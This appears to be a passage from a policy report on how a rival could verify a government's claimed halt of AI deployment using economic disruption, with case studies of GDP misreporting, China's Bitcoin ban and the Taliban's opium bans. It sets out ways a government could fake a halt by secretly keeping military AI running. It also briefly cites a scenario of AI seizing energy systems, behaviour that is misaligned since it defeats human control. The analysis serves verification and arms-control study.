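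Customers who hear that their bank's assistant will disappear at midnight may all try to use it that evening, and translators may raise their rates before they gain any new clients. Both could happen even if the halt is a sham and the assistant still works the next day. In that case, the panic should fade within days as people discover that little has changed. The receiver can therefore learn more from the third week than from the first morning, provided that people haven't yet adapted to a real halt.

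### Figures that the sender publishes

National statistics cover far more of the economy than a survey of bank phone lines, but the sender's government compiles them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, tested such figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places tend to become brighter as their economies grow, and a statistics office cannot alter the satellite data.

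An earlier version of the paper, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), sets out the method. In simplified form, it estimates the equation

ln(GDP) = *a* ln(lights) + *b* (autocracy × ln(lights)) + other terms,

where the other terms allow for autocracy itself and for fixed differences between countries and between years. If *b* is positive, the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez found that it was positive, and concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A summary of the same title from the Becker Friedman Institute gives the example of true growth of 2% reported as 2.7%. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

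In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez tests several reasons why growth in autocracies might produce less light, including differences in industry, urbanisation and access to electricity, and finds that none accounts for the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth and before elections. It appeared in investment and government spending, which rely on the government's own estimates, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which outsiders can partly check.

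Other researchers have questioned how large the problem is and whether it is limited to autocracies. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) found that democracies overstate growth too, and that an overstatement of about 1% preceded a rise of 0.5% in the share of voters intending to support the government. It let the relationship between lights and GDP vary by country, which produced much smaller estimates of manipulation than those in an earlier version of Martinez's paper.

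The satellite data also have weaknesses. *Lost in Translation?* (2025), a review of economists' use of night lights, criticises their continued reliance on the older series that Martinez used, which blurs neighbouring places together and cannot distinguish very bright city centres from dimmer suburbs. The criticism matters most for studies of villages or small districts. Martinez compared whole countries, and the review says the older data predict economic activity better over large areas.

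Governments can also change how bright a country looks from space without falsifying anything. In a news story by Dunham, the remote-sensing researcher Christopher Kyba attributes dimming in France to deliberate decisions to turn off streetlights late at night.

Night lights are a useful check on official growth figures but a poor way to detect an AI halt. If a bank's AI phone assistant stops working, the bank's lights still come on, and they may stay on later while staff clear the backlog.

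Martinez's findings also suggest that a government's incentives affect its official figures. Among poor countries initially eligible for cheap loans and grants from the International Development Association, the gap between autocracies and democracies appeared only after countries had become too rich to qualify. Until then, looking poor had helped them keep that funding. A government that wants a rival to believe in its halt could likewise benefit from figures that make its economy look weak.

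A government that has really halted its AI might hide the losses from its own public, and so from the receiver too. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* (2022), Martinez observed that the Russian government had every reason to understate the damage from sanctions. But Martinez also thought that "a catastrophe is hard to hide", and gave Venezuela as an example. A fall of 1.6% is much easier to hide than Venezuela's collapse.

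Informed estimates of China's GDP growth in 2025 differ by at least two percentage points, which is more than the loss in the 1.6% example. The official figure was 5.0%. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) reports that the Bank of Finland's estimate was about one point lower and that Rhodium Group's was 2.5% to 3.0%.

Economists at the US Federal Reserve concluded in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) that China's recent official growth figures did not appear overstated. They built an alternative measure from data including industrial production, retail sales, property and other countries' exports to China, and it tracked official growth closely from 2020 to the end of 2024. Rhodium Group puts growth in 2024 at only 2.4% to 2.8%, so the two disagree even about the years they both cover. The Federal Reserve economists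 assume that official GDP is right about the long-run trend, so their measure is better at detecting fluctuations missing from the official figures than a steady exaggeration.

Smoothing matters more to a receiver than constant exaggeration. If a government always adds two percentage points to growth, a halt that removes 1.6 points still shows up as a fall of 1.6. But if officials smooth the figures, the fall may never appear. According to Barcelona and colleagues, Chinese growth dropped by about five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official figures showed little more than a gentle decline. They find much less smoothing since the pandemic, but a receiver could not rule out its return during a halt.

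Honestly reported national figures can also hide a lot of local disruption. Barcelona and colleagues note that even the strict lockdown of Shanghai in April 2022 did not greatly affect Chinese industrial production. Analysts who looked only at the national total could have missed that one of the world's largest cities had nearly shut down.

### Records that the sender cannot edit

The other party to a transaction also keeps records. In *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?*, Fernald and Spiegel (2019) measured China's imports using the exports its trading partners reported, which Beijing can't revise, and used this measure to judge which Chinese indicators tracked the economy best. A proxy in Yicai Global's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* is also based on trading partners' data. According to CSIS's *Measurement Muddle*, some experts track Russia's crude oil by combining its partners'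 trade data with satellite images and ship locations.

These methods work well for oil and machinery, which cross borders in countable shipments. Deployed AI mostly helps produce services, so halting it might not change a country's imports of goods until its people had lost enough income to buy less. Records kept by foreign customers of the country's service industries would be more useful.

Suppose a Dutch company buys technical support from a firm in the halted country and keeps dated records of every fault it reports and every reply it receives. If repairs averaged two days over the previous year and five in the week after the announcement, the company has both the baseline and the change. The sender might arrange better or worse service for foreigners, but it cannot alter the records the company already holds. Records from a few dozen such companies in several industries could give the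 receiver a much better indicator than GDP.

The Dutch company's records would still be an unusual sample. A short-staffed support firm may serve foreign clients first because they pay more, leaving domestic customers with the worst delays. The records could then look almost normal during a genuine halt.

Local publications could supply some of the missing evidence if censors let them. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compared reported GDP with night lights across cities. Signs of exaggerated GDP were weaker where social media carried articles with specific economic data, but articles about GDP without such data showed no similar association. This is only a correlation, but it gives analysts a reason to value a post that records yesterday's queue in minutes over one that just complains about it.

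### How far the evidence should change the receiver's mind

Even with perfect records, the receiver would still have to judge how much the disruption should change its belief that the halt is real. This depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observed disruption if the halt is real, divided by its probability if the halt is a sham. The receiver should multiply its prior odds that the halt is real by this ratio to get its new odds.

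The numbers in this example are invented, for a country that depends heavily on AI. If the halt is real, the receiver sees disruption with probability 0.95. In a complete sham the probability is 0.1, to allow for panic, accidents and unrelated shocks. In a selective sham it is 0.9, because public services really stop. If the two shams are equally likely, the overall probability of disruption under a sham is 0.5.

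Seeing disruption therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. A receiver who began with even odds should put the chance of a genuine halt at about 66%. Seeing no disruption has a ratio of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, which lowers the chance to about 9%. The table also gives the results for a country with low dependence, where the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3.

| | Before looking | High dependence, disruption seen | High dependence, none seen | Low dependence, disruption seen | Low dependence, none seen |
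|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine halt | 50% | 66% | 9% | 60% | 47% |
| Complete sham | 25% | 3% | 82% | 10% | 30% |
| Selective sham | 25% | 31% | 9% | 30% | 23% |

When dependence on AI is high, a lack of disruption can disprove a halt much better than visible disruption can confirm one. Visible disruption nearly rules out a complete sham, but it raises the probability of a selective sham from 25% to 31%.

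More examples of the same disruption hardly help, because a selective sham that produces queues at one bank produces them at the others too. However many queues the receiver finds, the odds in favour of a genuine halt stay at about two to one. A receiver who saw queues at ten banks and applied the ratio of 1.9 ten times would wrongly arrive at odds of more than 600 to 1.

The result also depends on how the receiver expects a liar to behave. A government that knows its rival is watching the banks would probably choose a selective sham. If every sham were selective, visible disruption would raise the receiver's estimate of the chance that the halt is genuine from 50% to only 51%, while its absence would still lower the estimate to 33%.

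These probabilities refer to disruption that the analysts can detect, so they depend on how noisy the data are. Suppose again that a genuine halt lowers output by 1.6%, that the analysts need a fall of two standard errors to count it as disruption, and that the only alternative is a complete sham. After one day they would detect a genuine halt only about 7% of the time, so finding nothing should lower their belief that the halt is genuine from 50% to just 49%, which gives the receiver almost no evidence for accusing the sender. After 32 days they would detect it about 85% of the time if nobody had adapted, and finding nothing should lower their belief from 50% to about 14%.

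In the country with low dependence, waiting longer would not make the test reliable, because even a genuine halt causes visible disruption only 30% of the time. If the receiver sees no disruption, there is still a 47% chance that the halt is genuine. If it treated the lack of disruption as proof of cheating and switched its own AI back on, it would be punishing an honest government almost half the time.

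## Disruption that is real although the halt is not

A receiver can mistakenly punish an honest government or mistakenly believe one that is cheating. To prevent the second mistake, the argument from disruption relies on premise 4, which holds that a sham halt would not produce the losses that a real one does. A sender can get around that premise by inventing losses, causing them in some other way, or switching off its public AI while keeping its secret systems running.

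### Invented, arranged and genuine losses

The easiest way to fake evidence of a halt is to invent losses. A ministry can publish a fall in output that never happened, and state newspapers can describe queues that don't exist. A receiver that relies on official figures and press reports might believe them. But analysts who phone a bank and get through in ten seconds will know that reports of long waits there are false, so invention works only for losses that outsiders can't check for themselves.

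A government can also cause losses on purpose. It might order a few big banks to answer their phones slowly while they go on using AI for work that customers never see. Or it might announce a halt on the morning of a large accidental outage and let engineers repair it slowly. The delays and lost business would be real in both cases, but a halt would not have caused them.

In a selective sham, the economic losses are real. A bank that loses its AI assistant, for example, hires people because it needs them. The only lie is the claim that all other AI systems are off too.

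| | Does public AI still run? | Are the losses real? | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented losses | Yes | No | Ringing the bank |
| Losses caused on purpose | Yes, at least out of customers' sight | Yes, but a halt did not cause them | Losses in the wrong places or the wrong order, or someone who talks |
| Selective sham | No | Yes | Nothing in the public economy |

A selective sham could leave the secret programme stronger than before. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, of which 80,000 serve the public and 5,000 run a secret military programme. If the country stops the public services and moves a quarter of their chips to the programme, the programme has 25,000 chips, five times as many as before. The earlier model of the sender's choice held the value of secret use fixed, so it understates how attractive this sham could be.

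Moving the chips would carry some risk of detection. The data centres' owners and staff would know that their machines were still busy, and a verifier watching the hardware might notice that the buildings were still drawing power. But analysts watching the bank would see only the longer queues and feel reassured, while the rival's army had more computing power than ever.

### Government services that stayed up

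A selective sham is possible only if the secret systems can work without the public ones. American AI companies already sell separate versions of their products to government, and accidental outages partly show how independent these versions are. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* describes a service for American public agencies, isolated from the company's commercial customers and run on a partner's infrastructure.

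On 23 June 2026, a fault affected five of Anthropic's public services, including the Claude website, the programming interface and the coding tool. *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (Anthropic, 2026) does not list Claude for Government among the affected services. In mid-November, Anthropic's status page (2026) showed the government service working normally while the website was degraded.

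Figures for longer periods mostly agree. The table compares the 90-day records that Anthropic showed on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and 26 August (Anthropic, 2026) with one from OpenAI (2026). OpenAI lists its government service under FedRAMP, the American security programme for cloud services that federal agencies use.

| Company and period | Government service available | Main public chat service available |
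|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.92% | 98.82% |
| Anthropic, 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 100.0% | 99.36% |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 100% | 99.91% |

In the first of these periods, the Claude website lost the equivalent of about 25 hours and the government service lost less than two.

The government versions are not fully independent, though. Claude for Government failed together with public services on 25 February, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), and again on 2 March, according to its *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026). Government customers can also have problems of their own, as OpenAI's *FedRAMP workspaces and API orgs have degraded performance* (2026) shows for 15 June. OpenAI's figures are weak evidence of separation, because its public coding tool, Codex, also had 100% availability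 in those months.

These records all come from the companies themselves and describe accidents. A service with fewer users and slower updates might fail less often anyway. Still, a government version has repeatedly kept working while the public one failed, and an operator who deliberately stopped the public services could choose which others to keep running.

A cheating government would probably have to stop some of its own services too. Anthropic's *Claude for government* advertises an assistant that answers residents' questions about food assistance and housing at any hour, and a foreign analyst could notice if it kept replying during the halt. Outsiders can't query the systems that would worry a rival more. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes models that only American national security agencies can use, in classified environments. The company's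 public status page doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell from it whether they are running, even on an ordinary day.

### Losses that are hard to stage

Arranged losses should be easiest to sustain in a few places for a short time. A government that can quietly instruct three banks may struggle to also instruct translation agencies, payment companies, software firms and visa offices. These organizations have little in common except their use of AI, so it is hard to explain without a real halt why they would all suffer losses at once, with the worst losses where people used AI most.

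In a genuine halt, the losses should also come in a certain order, from phone queues in the first minutes to backlogs that keep growing after new staff have shortened the queues. A government faking a halt might stage the queues but forget to stage the recovery. A bank manager who knows the assistant could return at any moment has no reason to hire more staff, so queues that last for months without any hiring look suspicious.

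Months of disruption also give people time to reveal a deception. Suppose that faking the losses requires the silence of one manager at each of 200 companies, and that each manager has a 1% chance of talking within six months. If the managers act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. With three companies it would be 97%. The 1% is invented, and fear of a harsh government could make it much smaller, but a deception that needs hundreds of willing companies is fragile.

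Private companies provide better evidence than state-owned ones because they bear their own losses, and so may ask for compensation, lobby for an exemption or sue. A state-owned bank whose losses the treasury covers has less reason to complain, and its managers may owe their jobs to the people faking the halt.

Witnesses abroad, like the Dutch company with its log of repairs, are useful because the government claiming the halt can't influence them. If a call centre in Manila suddenly won contracts from that country, its managers would have no reason to help a foreign government deceive anyone.

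A receiver that found all of this could be fairly confident that the public services had stopped, but a selective sham would pass all these tests too. It also requires far fewer people to keep quiet. The bank's manager has nothing to hide and complains sincerely. The people who know about the secret systems are mostly those who run them, and the government presumably chose them for their discretion.

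Nor does a messier shutdown deserve more trust, since a cheat that wanted to look convincing could simply give its companies no notice.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Governments have banned other activities that people then had reason to hide, and outsiders have tried to work out whether those activities really stopped. One is mining Bitcoin, a digital currency. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses for a chance to earn new coins. The *hashrate* is the number of guesses all the world's miners make per second, and anyone can estimate it from Bitcoin's public records.

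China had about 67% of the world's Bitcoin hashrate in September 2020. The government ordered miners to stop in June 2021. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), China's reported share was zero in July and August, 22% in September and 21% in January 2022.

Bitcoin's public records don't show where a miner is. The Cambridge researchers got locations from mining pools, which are services that let miners combine their computing power and share the earnings. A pool can see roughly where each member connects from, but a miner can disguise this with a VPN or another proxy.

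The September figure made the researchers suspicious because China's reported hashrate had gone from nothing to 30.47 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) in one month. Miners could hardly have found or built that many hidden sites so quickly, so the researchers thought it more likely that many had never stopped. These miners would have hidden behind foreign proxies at first, then grown confident enough to use Chinese ones. Chinese proxies are more profitable because miners with slow connections can lose their reward. The data already contained signs of such disguises. Germany had 3% of the world's reported hashrate and Ireland 2%, although the researchers knew of no meaningful mining in either country.

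The hashrate outside China is a further clue, and it can be calculated from the published numbers. Dividing a country's reported hashrate by its share gives the world total, and subtracting China's hashrate leaves the rest of the world's.

| Exahashes per second | World | Reported in China | Reported elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 120.7 | 0 | 120.7 |
| September 2021 | 136.7 | 30.5 | 106.2 |
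| January 2022 | 187.6 | 39.6 | 148.0 |

Mining outside China apparently shrank by 12% in September, just when miners who had left China should have been setting up abroad. If the missing 14.5 exahashes came from machines in China that had appeared to be abroad in August, they would account for nearly half of China's sudden return. Shares can also mislead, as the table shows China's share slipping slightly between September and January while its reported hashrate grew by 30%.

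The world's total hashrate was harder to disguise, because a machine behind a proxy still adds to it. The total fell to 57.47 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021. By late December it was back to 193.64, close to its level before the ban. About 70% of the world's mining had therefore stopped at the lowest point, which is strong evidence that many Chinese machines really did shut down.

The fall in total hashrate is not evidence that every miner in China stopped. The total couldn't show where the remaining machines were, so some could have been in China throughout. It also couldn't distinguish miners who had quit from those who were shipping their machines to Kazakhstan, which had 18% of the reported hashrate by August. The disruption was real, but anyone who took it as proof of a complete halt would have been wrong.

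The Chinese government does seem to have been trying to stop the mining. Forkast (2022) reports that the authorities searched for hidden miners by checking for unusual electricity use and for internet addresses linked to mining pools. The country's anti-corruption agency also warned that some public servants were mining with state resources. An anonymous source at a Chinese company that repairs mining machines told Forkast that most of the company's clients were still in China. This remark is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the Cambridge data. If a government with its own police and electricity records had trouble finding the miners, a rival abroad would have had more trouble.

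### The Taliban's bans on opium

The Taliban have banned opium poppies in Afghanistan twice, in 2000 and 2022. The first ban lasted one growing season before they lost power, so the second is a better test. They announced it in April 2022 and enforced it from the 2023 season. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates the crop every year, and the estimates below come from its *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), except for the 2022 harvest figure, from KabulNow (2026), and the 2026 figures, from Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026).

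| Year | Land under poppy (hectares) | Opium harvest (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | Over 43,000 | Just under 1,500 |

Without such estimates, an observer might have looked at prices. A kilogram of dry opium cost less than $100 on average before the ban and $780 in 2024. That rise alone would not prove that the crop had gone, because traders held large stocks from earlier harvests and they profit from a high price whatever causes it. The value of ten tons in a warehouse would have risen from under $1 million to $7.8 million.

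The price rise therefore fits a ban that farmers obeyed, but it would also fit traders holding back their stocks while buyers expected a shortage. A government could also sincerely stop the planting while well-placed traders sold old opium at eight times the old price. Insiders could profit from an AI halt in the same way. If the president's cousin owns the agency that supplies human phone staff, the disruption that causes queues at the bank also brings the agency business, and the ruling circle loses less than the analysts suppose.

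Later price changes were an even poorer guide to the size of the harvest. In 2025 the harvest shrank by 32%, but the price also fell, by about a quarter, to $570. In 2026 the harvest grew fivefold, but the price fell by only 12%, to $500. UNODC suspects that opium from other countries helped lower the price in 2025. In two countries near Afghanistan, the area of poppy that the authorities destroyed more than doubled between 2022 and 2023.

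Stocks also delayed the effects on users abroad. The three harvests from 2023 to 2025 together came to about a sixth of the 2022 harvest, yet traffickers kept supplies moving. In June 2026, according to KabulNow, UNODC thought the stocks could last until the end of the year. The UN's 2026 drug report found early signs, according to Global Issues, that heroin supplies in Europe were falling. Someone who judged the ban by heroin use in Europe might have thought it a sham for years after nearly all the poppies were gone.

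Satellite images of the fields, unlike prices, could show whether farmers had stopped growing opium poppy. In Helmand province, long the centre of the trade, UNODC's estimate of the area under poppy fell from 122,045 hectares in 2022 to 142 in 2023, a drop that traders holding back stocks could not have caused.

Even so, the images needed checking on the ground. In northern Kandahar, UNODC found that many fields that looked like poppy from above were growing cumin. Its analysts learned to separate the two by comparing images from different dates, since farmers harvest poppy earlier. In central Badakhshan, drought had ruined many poppy fields, so the first reading of the images found only a few, although farmers had sown about as much poppy as the year before. The images also can't show how much opium is stored in warehouses. The ban covered both growing and trafficking, but only the growing,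 which satellites could see, nearly stopped. A sham halt that stopped only the visible activity would look much the same from outside, though there is no sign here that the Taliban planned it that way.

The Taliban's own figures were of little use. UNODC could not verify their claim to have destroyed more than 4,000 hectares of poppy in 2025. In 2026 they reported destroying 22,000 hectares, but UNODC, using images the authorities could not edit, still found four times as much poppy as the year before. An Afghan official, Qani, rejected that finding, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).

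Farmers' income from opium sales fell from about $1.4 billion in 2022 to $113 million in 2023, but their protests were a poor guide to where the ban was working. The deadly clashes that UNODC describes in 2025 took place in Badakhshan, where farmers were growing more poppy than before the ban and eradication teams still had crops to destroy. Helmand's farmers had lost far more, but there was little poppy left there to fight over. The authorities also cut off internet communications during the clashes, so outsiders may have heard only some of the complaints. Similarly, loud protests from companies during an AI halt might show that a government was enforcing its ban, but not that the ban was complete.

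The hardship that made the ban look sincere also helped to undermine it. According to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026), UNODC blamed deepening poverty for the new planting, much of it in small plots that farmers had concealed. Farmers interviewed for Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) gave similar reasons, describing debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops in the three provinces with significant increases. Two other Afghans had gone to Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy. A sincere AI halt could weaken in the same ways if struggling companies secretly resumed AI work or moved it to countries that still allowed it.

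### What outsiders could measure

In both bans, the best evidence came from observing the forbidden activity itself. Poppies cover land that satellites can photograph, and mining adds to a public total. Opium prices and farmers' protests were much harder to interpret. Economic disruption after an AI halt is similarly weak evidence, because it shows what people lose when their AI stops but not whether any AI is still running.

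| | What outsiders measured | Who controlled the evidence | Could the activity resume unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining | World hashrate, and miners' apparent locations | Nobody could edit the total, but miners could disguise where they were | Yes within China, though the world total would rise |
| Opium | Fields, prices, seizures and farmers' income | Outsiders had the images, while the Taliban controlled the country that ground teams had to visit | In small plots, but large-scale planting showed up within a season |
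| AI deployment halt | Queues, prices, outages and hiring | Companies, their customers and partners abroad, with the government controlling official figures | Yes, if the AI serves no outside customers |

AI has no public total of computing power like Bitcoin's. Even a well-disguised Bitcoin miner adds to that total, because it has to send results to a worldwide network to earn anything, but a military AI model can run for years without sending anything outside the building.

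The analysts would have one advantage over those who studied opium, because a bank can't store answered calls the way a trader stores opium. No stockpile would hide the loss of the bank's AI assistant. Software that AI has already written is more like stored opium, since it could still be used after a halt.

Both bans may also make detection look easier than it would be in a selective sham. Beijing and the Taliban appear to have wanted the activity to stop, and the people hiding it were miners and farmers. In a selective sham, the government itself hides the activity, and it controls the police, the official statistics and foreigners' visas.

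A government could also resume much faster than the farmers did. Poppies take months to grow, and the northern harvest normally ends in July, but UNODC did not publish its finding of a revival until the end of October. A government that still had its chips and models could restart a secret system within hours, without shortening the wait for the bank's customers.

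## Whether more dependence makes verification easier

Most people in China never mined Bitcoin, so the mining ban changed little in their daily lives. An AI halt would be much more noticeable in a country where AI answers most calls and screens most payments. Verifying a halt might therefore seem to get easier for a receiver as countries rely more on AI.

There is a good case that more dependence makes verification easier. A halt would cause larger losses, which analysts could detect sooner. If the 1.6% fall in the earlier example were twice as large, they could detect it in eight days instead of 32. Faking larger losses would also require more people to keep quiet. If 400 managers knew the secret instead of the earlier 200, the chance that they would all stay silent would drop from 13% to less than 2%. A cheat that really does stop its public AI would lose more, which should deter it unless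 the reward for being believed grows too.

But dependence also changes which governments halt, what they switch off and how they prepare, and these changes can make the evidence worse.

### Clear evidence of unlikely halts

The more a country depends on AI, the less willing its government will be to stop it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects the most visible losses from restraining AI development to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes officials who know they should take a system offline but won't, because it earns money, essential services need it, or they have staked their own reputations on it. The same pressures could end a genuine halt early.

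The American government caused a short shutdown in June 2026, but it isn't clear that dependence shortened it. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government relaxed the controls 18 days later, on 30 June (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but the official reason for beginning to restore access was that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards. Customers could also use Anthropic's other models throughout.

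The receiver could expect to detect an 18-day national halt in time only if output fell by at least 2.1%, or by 3.7% if each day's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the next. A highly dependent country might well lose that much. A 5% fall would show in about three days, so even a short halt there could be visible.

The rarity of genuine halts is a harder problem. Suppose that only 20% of halts announced by highly dependent countries are genuine, and that complete and selective shams are equally common. With the earlier probabilities of disruption, a receiver that sees disruption should put the chance of a genuine halt at 32%. In the earlier example of a country with little dependence, where half of announced halts were genuine, the chance was 47% even when the receiver saw no disruption.

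However, dependence should also discourage selective shams, leaving mostly complete ones. If 20% of announcements are genuine, 10% are selective shams and 70% are complete shams, seeing disruption raises the probability that a halt is genuine from 20% to 54%. The rarity of genuine halts therefore harms verification most when dependence deters sincere governments more than selective cheats. That could easily happen, since a sincere government also gives up the secret systems that a selective cheat would keep.

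### What exemptions leave running

No sensible government would switch off an AI system that keeps a power grid stable or a hospital open unless it had a replacement ready, so the most dramatic failures would probably never happen, even in a genuine halt.

The June restrictions show who might get special treatment. An earlier story in Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned first to what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones.

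Future American shutdowns may have similar gaps. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. When writing the rules, the homeland security secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether users could move to a backup or an earlier version of the AI. As drafted, the bill covers only companies that offer their AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A shutdown order would therefore not cover any system the government had built for its own use.

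Exemptions also leave chips running that someone could use for other work. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a cluster of a few. If a hospital network needs 900 chips but declares 1,000, the spare 100 could run twelve copies of a military model that needs eight chips per copy.

Exempt users can still help the receiver by providing a comparison. If hold times at banks rise from one minute to twenty while those at exempt hospitals stay at two, a halt is a better explanation than a telephone fault or a cyberattack, which would probably have affected both. An exemption can also make a sincere government willing to accept a halt it would otherwise refuse. But neither benefit helps the receiver find the twelve copies of the military model, which would require checking what the hospital network's chips were doing.

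### The careful sender's problem

Governments have good reasons to prepare for a shutdown even if nobody is monitoring them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, warns that interrupting a dangerous system could create an even greater hazard. It finds shutdown most useful as part of a wider plan with well-tested procedures. A careful government would prepare backup systems, train staff and switch off one service at a time, which would make its halt harder to see by reducing the disruption.

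The June order is a good example of the opposite. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing both models. Much of any trouble this caused customers came from the lack of warning, and it would have been the same whatever the government's motives. Ted Lieu, the congressman who introduced the kill switch bill with Nathaniel Moran, complains in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026) that Washington had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". He wants officials to restrict a system before they shut it down. Such a shutdown is bad policy, but a rival could confirm it very easily.

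A sender's preparation could badly mislead a receiver. Suppose a careless halt causes visible disruption 95% of the time, a careful one causes it 40% of the time, and a complete sham appears to cause it 10% of the time. The receiver initially thinks a genuine halt and a complete sham are equally likely, then sees no disruption. If it knows the sender prepared carefully, it should put the chance of a genuine halt at 40%. If it wrongly assumes the sender was careless, it will put the chance at about 5% and probably accuse an honest government of lying.

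Some countries may prepare better than others. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, report that China's top authorities have called for the country to prepare for emergencies caused by AI. If China prepared well and the United States did not, a sincere Chinese halt could cause less disruption, and so look less convincing, than a sincere American one.

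The best reply is that preparation leaves evidence too. A bank that will lose its AI assistant in June has to hire and train people in April, and foreign analysts can read the job advertisements. The receiver should be cautious with this evidence, because banks might also keep reserve staff in case of ordinary outages. It would learn more if forty reserve staff started taking 4,000 calls a day on the announced date and continued for months. A gradual shutdown can also be quite easy to recognise if the sender publishes its timetable, because losses that grow on each of ten pre-announced dates are hard to blame on a strike.

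### Rivals with different needs

Two rivals that halt AI together may not depend on it equally. A week without economic disruption could then be grounds for accusing the more dependent country's government of faking its halt, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the other country had halted. The less dependent country could therefore fake its halt entirely with little fear that the lack of disruption would expose it.

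Some countries also depend on AI that another country controls. In early June Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it within days because of the American order, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that European officials were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. A government in that position could announce a halt on the day its supplier cut it off, then point to the resulting losses as proof that the halt was genuine, even though its domestic and military systems might still be running.

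The receiver can allow for these differences by judging each country against its own expected losses. Rivals could also agree to different checks, with the less dependent country accepting more inspections because its economic losses would be weaker evidence of a halt. That would be hard to negotiate, since the country with the smallest visible losses might have to open the most military sites. Agreement may still be possible. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mutual distrust.

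### Harm as evidence

It is somewhat ugly for a government to pass a test because its citizens can't reach their bank. Those citizens did not choose the halt, and some could suffer more than inconvenience. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a scenario in which countries remove AI from critical infrastructure after it has seized control of energy systems. Public services then degrade, which fuels unrest. Anyone who welcomed such unrest as evidence of a genuine halt would be hoping for other people's misery.

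One can reply that the harm is a by-product of the halt. The sender halts because it thinks the AI is dangerous, or because it has promised to, and this causes queues. Analysts can count the people in those queues without making them longer, and nobody has to demand that the queues exist.

This reply works only if the halting government ignores what its rival's analysts will conclude. Once it knows that its rival trusts visible hardship, it has a reason not to fund reserve staff, who would reduce the hardship and make the halt look fake. This incentive applies equally to sincere and cheating governments, even if the rival never asks for anyone to suffer.

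The receiver can reduce the pressure by announcing in advance what it will count. It could give no credit for failures in hospitals, emergency services or power supply, which would be exempt in most halts anyway. It could also give as much credit for proof that people have taken over the work as for proof that the work is not being done. A bank could then show its new payroll and let the receiver check that the new staff are answering the phones, which would be as convincing as an hour-long queue.

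### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Rivals that expected to rely on economic evidence could improve it with the measures suggested below. No published verification scheme appears to include any of them in this form, although some existing work comes close.

Analysts could agree on the indicators and their baselines before any halt begins. If they choose indicators afterwards, they can nearly always find one that has moved, whereas an agreed list limits false alarms and makes accusations easier to defend. But if the sender knows the list, it can manipulate the indicators. For example, it could overstaff the chosen phone lines for a few months to improve the baseline, then remove the extra staff on the day it announces the halt so that service gets worse.

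Disruption would be harder to fake if the organisations to be checked were drawn at random from a long list. Suppose the rivals agree on 200 organisations, and the receiver draws 20 of them after the halt begins. A cheat that can stage trouble at only 30 of the 200 should expect to cover about three of the 20. The check would still miss a selective halt, in which the cheat really cuts off AI at the listed organisations but keeps running it elsewhere.

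In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) links some recent outages to faulty patches that IT teams installed to fix security flaws found by AI. Even an honest baseline taken from such a period would include more outages than usual. A halt might reduce outages of this kind, because AI would no longer be finding new flaws to patch.

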